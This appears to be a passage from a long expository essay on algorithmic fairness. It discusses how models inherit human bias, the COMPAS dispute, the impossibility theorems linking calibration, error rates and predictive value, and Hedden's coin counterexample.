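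The lending results do not fit this pattern. Under bias reversal, removing the staff's bias against men would have made the model less generous to men, but it made the model more generous. This is probably because bias reversal depends on decision-makers using information that the records lack, and the simulated lending staff used only recorded information and chance.

Inconsistency offers another explanation, which Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, worked out in theory. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has one interview slot and two applicants, one from group A and one from group B. Applicants from A would pass the interview 60% of the time and applicants from B 30%, but the recruiter prefers group B. His choices also vary with his mood and the weather, so he sometimes picks the applicant from A. The company's files record who passed, and treat anyone he did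 not interview as not having passed. After 1,000 such choices, a model trained on the files sees one of these patterns:

| How often the recruiter picks A | Passes recorded for A | Passes recorded for B | Whom the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 240 | 180 | A, every time |
| 30% of the time | 180 | 210 | B, every time |

In the first row, the recruiter's inconsistency gave group A enough interviews for its higher pass rate to show, so the model corrects his preference. In the second row, group A got too few interviews for that, so the model turns his preference into a fixed rule. Applicants from A then lose even the 300 interviews they used to get through his changes of mood. With these pass rates, the model switches from one result to the other at one choice in three.

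Even the model in the first row underestimates group A. In its files, A applicants appear a third more likely to pass, when they are actually twice as likely. Cowgill proves that this kind of training removes the bias completely only if the recruiter had been choosing at random, which no employer would want. The theory also implies a problem for companies that ask experts to label their training data, because experts tend to be consistent and so produce fewer accidental experiments.

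*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment that supports part of this account. A large company had trained a model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs to predict which applicants would get an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. About half of the 800, chosen at random, went straight to interview, and the rest went to the company's usual screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

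Applicants whom the model picked but the screeners would have rejected passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both would have picked, and those the company hired were more productive, measured by the amount of code they added and deleted. Cowgill reports that the model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. However, the unfinished 2020 draft has empty sections on differences between types of applicant and on the role of inconsistency, so it gives no figures for the claim about women and minorities. The experiment covers one job at one company, and the interviewers who decided who passed may also have been biased.

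The third premise is therefore not true in general. Learning can preserve, reduce, reverse or worsen a human bias, depending on the target, how the developer handles missing outcomes, and how consistent the original decisions were. But none of these studies found a model that removed bias altogether, so a defender of the argument can still rely on the fourth premise.

### Wrong records and correct ones

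Whether a developer can correct inherited unfairness depends on what is wrong with the record. A developer can replace a faulty target, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed with the hospital software. Their new target left 16% of the excess illness among Black patients in place, but a better measure of health might reduce that further, and the premise doesn't rule this out.

The case is different when the records are accurate but the world they describe is unequal. A bank that rechecks its files on disabled borrowers will find the same missed payments. The fourth premise seems to hold here, at least for corrections to the data.

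In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the source of the unfairness is prediction itself. Every prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people during the period the data cover, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror and rejects three popular responses, from debates about criminal justice, to the inequality it reflects.

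One response to racial disparity in forecasts is to drop inputs that correlate with race. This makes the forecast less accurate, and it cannot remove the disparity without ruining the forecast, because the predicted event itself occurs at different rates across racial groups. A second response is to adjust scores until the groups match. Reformers often want this because they believe, with good reason in Mayson's view, that arrests exaggerate differences in offending. But unless someone knows how often each group really offends, the adjusted scores don't correspond to anything measured. A third response is to abandon algorithms and return to judges, who also predict from the past, but less precisely and without a formula that others can examine.

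Mayson and Rambachan and Roth can both be right, even though Rambachan and Roth's paper puts a question mark after Mayson's phrase, because they address different questions. Rambachan and Roth ask how a model changes as the people who produced its data become more biased. Mayson argues that if an event happened more often to one group, a good forecast of that event will show it.

Mayson doesn't conclude that the injustice is inescapable. If the only available data misrepresent who commits serious crime, she argues, courts have no basis for predicting serious crime, and they should not predict "any arrest" instead because arrests are easier to count. If the data are sound, courts should change how they respond to the predictions. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could text him reminders and pay for his bus fare instead of jailing him. The predictions would be just as unequal,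 but the people flagged would get help, and anyone flagged by mistake would receive a few unnecessary text messages.

This is a serious problem for the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion, which infers that a system is unfair from the marks of past unfairness in its data. Mayson shows that how people use a prediction can keep those marks from making the system unfair. Her solution works less well for decisions about who gets something scarce. An employer with ten vacancies can offer training to the applicants it rejects, but it can still hire only ten people.

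### Two assumptions about the records

An observer can tell a wrong record from a correct one only by seeing the thing the record is meant to measure, and often nobody can see it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives the example of a college that wants students with "grit" but can observe only their scores on a questionnaire. The college has to assume something about how the scores relate to grit before it can decide whether its admissions are fair.

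Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are more or less accurate. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the quality that matters, so a difference between their records comes from distortion. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, apply both assumptions to reoffending, where police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime.

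Much depends on the choice. Suppose police rearrest 30% of people in group A and 20% in group B within two years of release, and a system flags those same percentages as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rearrests | 30% | 20% |
| *If the records reflect real differences:* | | |
| People who reoffend | 60% | 40% |
| Reoffenders whom police catch | 50% | 50% |
| *If the groups are alike:* | | |
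| People who reoffend | 40% | 40% |
| Reoffenders whom police catch | 75% | 50% |

In the first case, police miss half of the reoffenders in each group, so the system is right to flag more people in group A. In the second, it flags members of group A 50% more often than members of group B who behave the same way. The system, the disparity and the rearrest records are the same in both cases, so collecting more of these records would not show which case is real.

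The assumptions also call for opposite remedies. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records are accurate, a system can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly. If the groups are alike, equalising their results prevents discrimination. But if the groups differ, equalising their results means that members of the group that does better on the task get worse decisions than less able members of the other. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the supposed clash between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups is a disagreement about which assumption is true.

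Evidence can sometimes show whether a recorded difference between groups is real or a distortion in the records. Obermeyer and colleagues compared medical costs with laboratory results and found that costs were a misleading measure of health. Groups may also differ somewhat while the records exaggerate the difference.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal". A college might accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less well prepared but still hold that it should treat them as equal to other applicants, because no applicant chose their local school. No measurement could refute this view, since it is about responsibility. The inheritance argument needs a principle like this, because a correct record's unjust history does not by itself show that a decision based on the record is unfair.

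Even with perfect records, and so no unfairness to inherit, a yes-or-no decision cannot treat all similar people similarly, because two applicants on either side of the threshold may be almost identical and get opposite answers. If that counts as unfairness, every exam with a pass mark is unfair, whether a person or a machine grades it.

### Unfair compared with what?

Someone has to decide who gets bail, so a court that rejects an imperfect algorithm will rely on a judge, who is also imperfect. Mayson expects judges' predictions to be just as unequal as an algorithm's. Researchers have tried to check this empirical claim.

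The best-known attempt is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). In the United States, a judge deciding where a defendant will await trial is supposed to consider what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained a model to predict this. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so to compare the model with the judges, the researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

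A lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80. Because cases are assigned at random, the two judges' defendants should be alike on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour they know, and let the model choose ten of them to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge did.

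In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following the model could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. Courts could achieve this while also significantly reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The researchers found similar results in national data. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges themselves. Judges seem to react to things that carry no real information, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood that day, and a model that learns only their general tendencies leaves these out.

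These results come from simulating a policy that no court had tried. The simulation assumes that judges would follow the model's recommendations. It also relies on crime records, so if police are more likely to catch members of some groups, the model's forecasts and the measure of its success are distorted in the same way. And judges may reasonably care about things other than the risk of crime, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

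How judges would use such a model in practice is uncertain. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, in some cases with an estimate of the chance of reoffending. Seeing the estimate lowered the probability that judges would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for a relatively poor defendant. An algorithm that looks fair in a simulation could still widen a disparity once people interpret its scores.

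More sophisticated models do not reliably reduce disparities. Hu and colleagues cite research by Fuster and colleagues, who put machine-learning predictions into a simple economic model of the credit market and found that the algorithms increased differences in interest rates, both between racial groups and within them.

Comparing a model with human decision-makers can also change how its faults look. Cowgill points out that a model that gives applicants a lower score for having no experience may still help them if human screeners were penalising inexperience more heavily. Amazon's résumé tool was biased, as its lower scores for the word "women's" show, but only a comparison with Amazon's recruiters could have shown whether women would have done better or worse with them.

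Such comparisons do not refute the sceptic's claim that no system is free of unfairness, because a model can be fairer than a judge and still be unfair. But they do show that this claim, even if true, is not by itself a reason to leave the decision to people.

### One system applied everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object that comparing one system with one decision-maker can miss what happens when many organisations use the same system. They argue that an arbitrary rejection is not usually a special moral concern. It becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the same person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

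Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The chance that all ten will reject a particular qualified applicant is about six in a million. If all ten employers switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only 20%, the average error rate falls by a third, but one qualified applicant in five is now rejected by all ten. These applicants may have nothing in common except an unusual way of laying out a résumé, in which case comparing results by race or sex would not reveal the problem.

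The strength of the objection depends on how independent people's mistakes were before automation. If all ten recruiters distrusted the same foreign-sounding names, applicants with those names were already being rejected everywhere, and a shared program with fewer errors might help them. The objection is strongest where human decisions used to vary and a few vendors now supply most of the market. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that the same people are not always rejected.

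Uniform rejection also keeps employers from getting the information that could correct it. If every employer uses a model that rejects a certain type of applicant, nobody hires one, and no record will ever show that the model was wrong. Inconsistent recruiters used to produce that evidence by hiring some of these applicants. Employers can still produce it deliberately by interviewing some of the people whose suitability is least certain from the records, as Li and colleagues' exploring model does.

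## Group fairness criteria and the proof that they conflict

Anyone who says a model is fairer than a judge, or than an earlier version of itself, has to choose what to compare. Most fairness tests check whether some rate, such as the share of people flagged, is the same for every group. Researchers have proposed dozens of such criteria, but four come up often. In 2016 a dispute about software used in American courts showed that a system can satisfy one of them and clearly fail another. Researchers soon proved that almost any imperfect system will do this when the groups have different base rates.

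### Four criteria

In the formulas below, TP is the number of people in a group whom the system flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly, FN the number it misses, and TN the number it correctly leaves unflagged.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | "The system picks fewer of us." |
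| Equalised odds | False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP) | "Its mistakes fall more heavily on us." |
| Equal positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | "When it flags one of us, it is more often wrong." |
| Calibration | At each score, the share of people with that score for whom the outcome is true | "The same score means something different for us." |

Calibration applies to scores. The other three apply to the yes-or-no decisions that someone makes from the scores.

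Demographic parity does not depend on whether the predictions are true. The clinic that offers bone scans would fail it, because more women than men break hips. To pass, the clinic would have to turn away women at risk or scan men who don't need it. But an employer could pass by interviewing the best tenth of the male applicants and a random tenth of the women. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

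Equalised odds takes the recorded outcome as the truth. In a test of the hospital software that predicted cost, a very sick Black patient whose care cost little would count as correctly left out.

Two groups can have equal positive predictive values even when a system misses a much larger share of cases in one group than in the other. Suppose investigators flag 100 benefit claims from each group and are right about 80 in each, so the predictive values are equal. If the first group made 100 fraudulent claims and the second made 800, the investigators missed 20% of the fraudulent claims in the first group and 90% in the second.

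Calibration doesn't require a system to use all the information it could have. A bank could study the finances of every applicant from one group, but give everyone from another group a score of 0.8 because 80% of that group repay their loans. Both sets of scores would be calibrated. If the bank lent only to people who scored 0.85 or more, even the most reliable borrower in the second group would be refused a loan.

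### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial program developed by Northpointe (now equivant), estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the court used the resulting scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The program labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

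In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

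| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated medium or high risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low. Northpointe defended the score by its predictive values. A medium or high score was right about 60% of the time for both groups, which Northpointe took to mean that the score was equally informative about both. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion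 of racial bias. The company argued that unequal error rates are to be expected from an unbiased score when one group has more high scorers.

ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete. Equal predictive values matter to a judge deciding how much to trust a score, but a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to predict that he will. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. It also calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later records. This calculation refines the same complaint about errors because it compares people who later behaved alike.

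The figures are easy to confuse. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had been rated medium or high risk. In its reply, ProPublica wrongly described the 45% as the share of "higher risk" Black defendants whom the program had misclassified. That share was about 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica described.

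Some critics objected that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica found that, with that stricter cut-off, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the range of possible cut-offs.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had correctly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they did not reoffend, but had kept them if they did, so the data included 998 too many reoffenders. The two-year reoffending rate for all defendants should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%, and the predictive values on which Northpointe relied were too high. The false positive rates don't change, because they cover only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change.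 ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

Both sides were arguing about race, but COMPAS failed a test much like Northpointe's own that compared men with women. About 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why equal predictive values produce unequal errors

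Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings are connected by a simple identity. If p is a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system flags a share 1 − FNR of them, or pN(1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

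Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The system catches the same share of people with the outcome in both groups, so group A, which has more of them, has more correct flags. Because the predictive values are equal, group A also has proportionately more wrong flags. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people, since fewer members of group A are without the outcome. A member of group A without the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as someone without the outcome in the other group.

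A developer can make the false positive rates equal only by giving up some other equality. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean wrongly flagging 160 people instead of 40, and only half of the flags in group B would then be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would allow only 25 wrong flags. Keeping the PPV at 0.8 would then limit correct flags to 100, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A it is meant to find.

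The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If the program had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, against 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates alone was enough to produce a gap of 17 points (before rounding), whatever Northpointe intended. But the base rate p here is the rate of recorded rearrest, so any racial difference in how often police catch reoffenders distorts both sides' figures.

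Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If both groups have error rates of 20%, as group A does, the system selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. When base rates differ but error rates are equal, the selection rates can match only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. The system then flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so it has no predictive value. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a similar result for a model's inputs: when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything useful for prediction. It also extends the conflict from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them, so adding criteria to a test does not resolve the conflict.

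### Calibrated scores and equal predictive values

A system can be calibrated without having equal positive predictive value, or the reverse, though people often treat the two criteria as the same. Northpointe tested COMPAS for equal predictive values, while another group of its defenders tested it for calibration. COMPAS roughly satisfies both for race, which makes them easy to confuse.

Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or more, and all the flagged defendants scored either 0.6 or 0.9. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 60% of those who scored 0.6 reoffend, as do 90% of those who scored 0.9. In one group, 100 people scored 0.9 and 100 scored 0.6, so 150 of the 200 reoffend, a predictive value of 75%. In the other, 20 people scored 0.9 and 180 scored 0.6, so 126 of the 200 reoffend, a predictive value of 63%. The predictive values differ because more of the second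 group's flagged members scored right at the threshold.

Suppose each group has 100 people who scored 0.9 and 100 who scored 0.6. In the first group, 90 of those who scored 0.9 and 60 of those who scored 0.6 reoffend. In the second group, 75 reoffend at each score. The predictive value is 75% for both groups, but in the second group a higher score doesn't indicate a higher risk. A judge who read a score of 0.9 as a sign of greater danger would be right only about the first group.

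The distinction affects which criteria conflict. A system could flag 200 people in each of groups A and B and be right about 160 in each, which satisfies both demographic parity and equal predictive value. It would miss 68% of the people it should have found in group A and 20% in group B. But calibrated scores cannot have the same average in both groups, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, and the base rates differ.

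### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the people in each group who score 0.3, for example, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
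- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

For scores, the balance conditions are the equivalent of equalised odds. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof begins by adding up the scores. If 100 people in a group score 0.3, their scores total 30, and calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so the total of all the scores in a group equals the number of people in it with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For groups A and B, this gives two equations:

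500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200

The first equation simplifies to x = 1 − y and the second to 4x = 1 − y. Both hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, so everyone without the outcome must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

Turning the flags in the two-group example into calibrated scores shows how the conditions fail. Everyone flagged scores 0.8. Unflagged people score 0.2 in group A, where 100 of the 500 have the outcome, and 0.05 in group B, where 40 of the 800 do. People with the outcome then have similar average scores, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B. People without it average 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B.

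Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about who or what produces the scores. Their theorem applies equally to a neural network and to a panel of experienced judges who write down probabilities, so replacing software with people does not avoid the conflict.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Few systems predict people's behavior almost perfectly. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them, and the simplest way to satisfy all three is to give everyone the same score, which makes the score useless. A developer can also make the base rates equal artificially by changing how many records of each type go into the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who found that hiring data treated this way appeared to reach parity on the usual measures. When they used data from an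 audit study instead, a disparity of about 10% remained.

### Calibration with one error rate

Since the three conditions cannot all hold, a developer might keep calibration and try to equalise just one type of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that calibration is compatible with equalising at most one type of error, and that doing so usually reduces accuracy.

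Error rates can also be measured directly from scores. The false positive rate is then the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative rate is the average amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1. In the two-group example, both rates are 0.32 for group A. For group B, the false positive rate is about 0.09 and the false negative rate is about 0.35.

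For calibrated scores, a group's false negative rate is always (1 − p)/p times its false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. The two rates are therefore equal in group A, while in group B the false negative rate is four times the false positive rate. On a graph of one rate against the other, each group's possible calibrated scores lie on a straight line through zero, and the lines for groups with different base rates cross only at zero, where there are no errors. Unless the scores make no errors, the developer can match the groups on false positives, on false negatives or on a weighted mixture of the two, but not on more than one of these at once.

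If the developer cannot improve the scores of the group with the higher error rate, the only option is to make the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues showed that no method of doing this produces fewer errors than the crude one of picking some members of the better-served group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because, among people picked at random, the share with the outcome is the base rate.

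Group A has a slightly lower false negative rate. To equalize the rates, the developer would replace the scores of a random sixth of group A with 0.5, which would raise both of group A's error rates to 0.35. The false negative rates would then match, but the false positive gap between the groups would grow from 0.23 to 0.26. Some people with a clean record would get a score of 0.5 because of a random draw.

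The developer cannot match these groups on false positives. Even if the developer discarded all the information about group B and gave everyone in it a score of 0.2, its false positive rate would rise only to 0.2, still well below group A's 0.32. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise false positives in the COMPAS scores. Even giving every white defendant the same score would not have made the scores for white defendants as bad as those for Black defendants.

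They also tried the method on two other datasets. When predicting income, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but this widened the gap in false positive rates. When predicting heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older people on a weighted combination of the two error rates. The groups were already so close that matching them made the predictions only slightly worse. They suggest that developers may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to settle for a weak version of both. They add that the most useful change in the COMPAS case would be to predict more accurately for Black defendants, by collecting more data or using better inputs.

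### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality on all the criteria at once, but a system can still improve on several of them together. Suppose that better data let the developer halve the wrong flags in the two-group example, from 100 to 50 in group A and from 40 to 20 in group B, while still correctly flagging the same people. The predictive value rises from 80% to 89% in both groups, and the false negative rate stays at 20%. The false positive rates fall to 10% in group A and 2.5% in group B, which cuts the gap between them from 15 points to 7.5.

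Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, generalize this point to any scores that predict a yes-or-no outcome and are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They add the miscalibration between groups to the imbalance in the groups' average scores, giving more weight to the places where both groups have many members. This total always equals the mean squared error of the scores multiplied by a measure of how much the groups' shares differ between people with and without the outcome. In the two-group example, the mean squared error is 0.115. Group A makes up 71% of people with the outcome and 38% of people without it, a difference of 0.33, so the total is about 0.038. Those scores are calibrated within each group, so the whole total is imbalance.

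A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only convert one form of unfairness into another, and a correction that reduces accuracy increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard correction methods to the COMPAS data, reducing one form of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total went up. More accurate scores make the total smaller, but a small total does not prove fairness, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. The identity also does not show which form of unfairness is worse.

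Exact equality may also be more than anyone needs. Suppose group B had a base rate of 40% instead of 20%, and the system caught 320 of its 400 members with the outcome while wrongly flagging 90 people. The two groups would then compare as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% |

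In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for cases in which no error rate or predictive value differs between groups by more than five points. They found many such combinations of error rates and predictive values when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. The most combinations were possible when base rates were near 50% and predictions were accurate.

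They then tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected or social characteristic in five real datasets, on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes. For each combination, they checked whether a list of flagged people could approximately satisfy all three criteria at any length, if 30% of the people on it were flagged wrongly. They found at least one such length for 29 of the 32 combinations. One of the exceptions was a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. The criteria were easier to satisfy in data on travel times in New York, despite a larger gap of 21 points between racial groups, because the base rates were closer to 50%.

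This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The search program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose the lists, whereas a real system has to make its choices using inputs such as past grades or income. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that makes the right choices is a separate problem, though Hsu and colleagues have proposed a method for it. Dividing people by both race and sex also tends to produce larger differences in base rates, which leaves fewer solutions. A tolerance of five percentage points is also loose when errors are rare, because it would accept a false positive rate of 1% in one group and 6% in another.

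A developer could also apply one criterion to the scores and another to the decisions. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the original example, the developer could use a cruder score for group B, giving 0.5 to 320 people, of whom 160 have the outcome, and about 0.06 to everyone else. With a threshold of 0.4 for both groups, all the error rates are 20% and the scores are still calibrated. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so 80% of the people flagged in group A have the outcome, compared with only 50% in group B. The cruder score also flags 120 more people in group B who don't have the outcome than the original score did.

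The conflict can also disappear when a system predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system's only input is whether a person is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group has far more members in the upper half, but within each half the groups are alike. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people with the same true value always get the same prediction, even though the predictions are far from perfect. The example depends on the groups being alike within each half, and Elzayn and Goldin identify conditions under which the conflict returns.

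All these results treat the base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. Borrowers, for example, have more reason to keep up repayments if doing so reliably leads to a cheaper loan. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when people respond like this, a rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even if the groups start with very different costs. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. The proof shows that such a rule exists within a theoretical model. To use it, a bank or court would have to know how strongly each group responds to incentives, and people would have to understand the rule well enough to respond to it.

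## Whether fairness requires any of the group criteria

The conflict between the criteria matters only if fairness requires more than one of them. If a fair system can have unequal false positive rates, then unequal rates do not prove unfairness, and it does not matter that calibration usually rules out equal ones. Some scholars conclude from the theorems that every prediction must be unfair to somebody. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude mainly that several faulty criteria are incompatible. One way to decide between these readings is to look for a plainly fair system and see which criteria it fails.

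### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, finds such a system in an invented game. Each person receives a weighted coin at random, with a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. A predictor has to say whose coins will land heads. It gives each person the number on the label as a score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs:

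1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor meets it.
2. The coin predictor is fair. It ignores the rooms, the labels are not a proxy for the rooms, and no other method would predict better.
3. With some distributions of coins, the coin predictor fails every criterion except calibration.
4. So fairness requires none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration.

"Fair" here means that the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their group. Hedden works through 11 criteria with 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly in proportion to their labels, so nine of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads, for example.

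| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the differences, which arise because the coins in Room A are easier to predict. To raise Room A's false positive rate to about 40%, the predictor would have to call heads for someone whose coin lands heads one time in eight.

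Hedden argues that nobody would be treated worse because of their room even if prizes and losses were attached to the predictions, in reply to the possible objection that guesses about coins are too trivial to be unfair. The argument also applies to any group of borrowers sorted at random into two rooms, with any calibrated predictor of repayment. Injustice may have made some of the borrowers poor, but the predictor is not unfair to them because of their room, whatever the error rates are.

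Hedden concedes that race is very different from a room. Race has a history of oppression, and it influences how people live and what a predictor can learn about them. Real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires a criterion, though it leaves open whether fairness requires one for certain kinds of prediction.

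### How people differ from coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the argument for coins but deny that it carries over to most predictions about people. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but the same defendant can't be released a thousand times, so a developer estimates his risk from what other defendants did. They compare car insurance priced only on a driver's own record with insurance priced also on the accidents of people like her, such as drivers her age. Under the second method, she may pay for how strangers drive. They argue that this method fails to treat her as an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it.

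Preventing serious harm, for example, can often justify the prediction. But the prediction may then be fair only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which may require equal error rates. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden has not ruled out every criterion, and do not claim to know which one applies.

Hedden's version with borrowers weakens this reply. A predictor trained on other people's records may fail to treat each borrower as an individual, but any such failure is the same in both rooms. Dividing the same borrowers between the rooms differently would change each room's error rates without changing how the predictor treats anyone.

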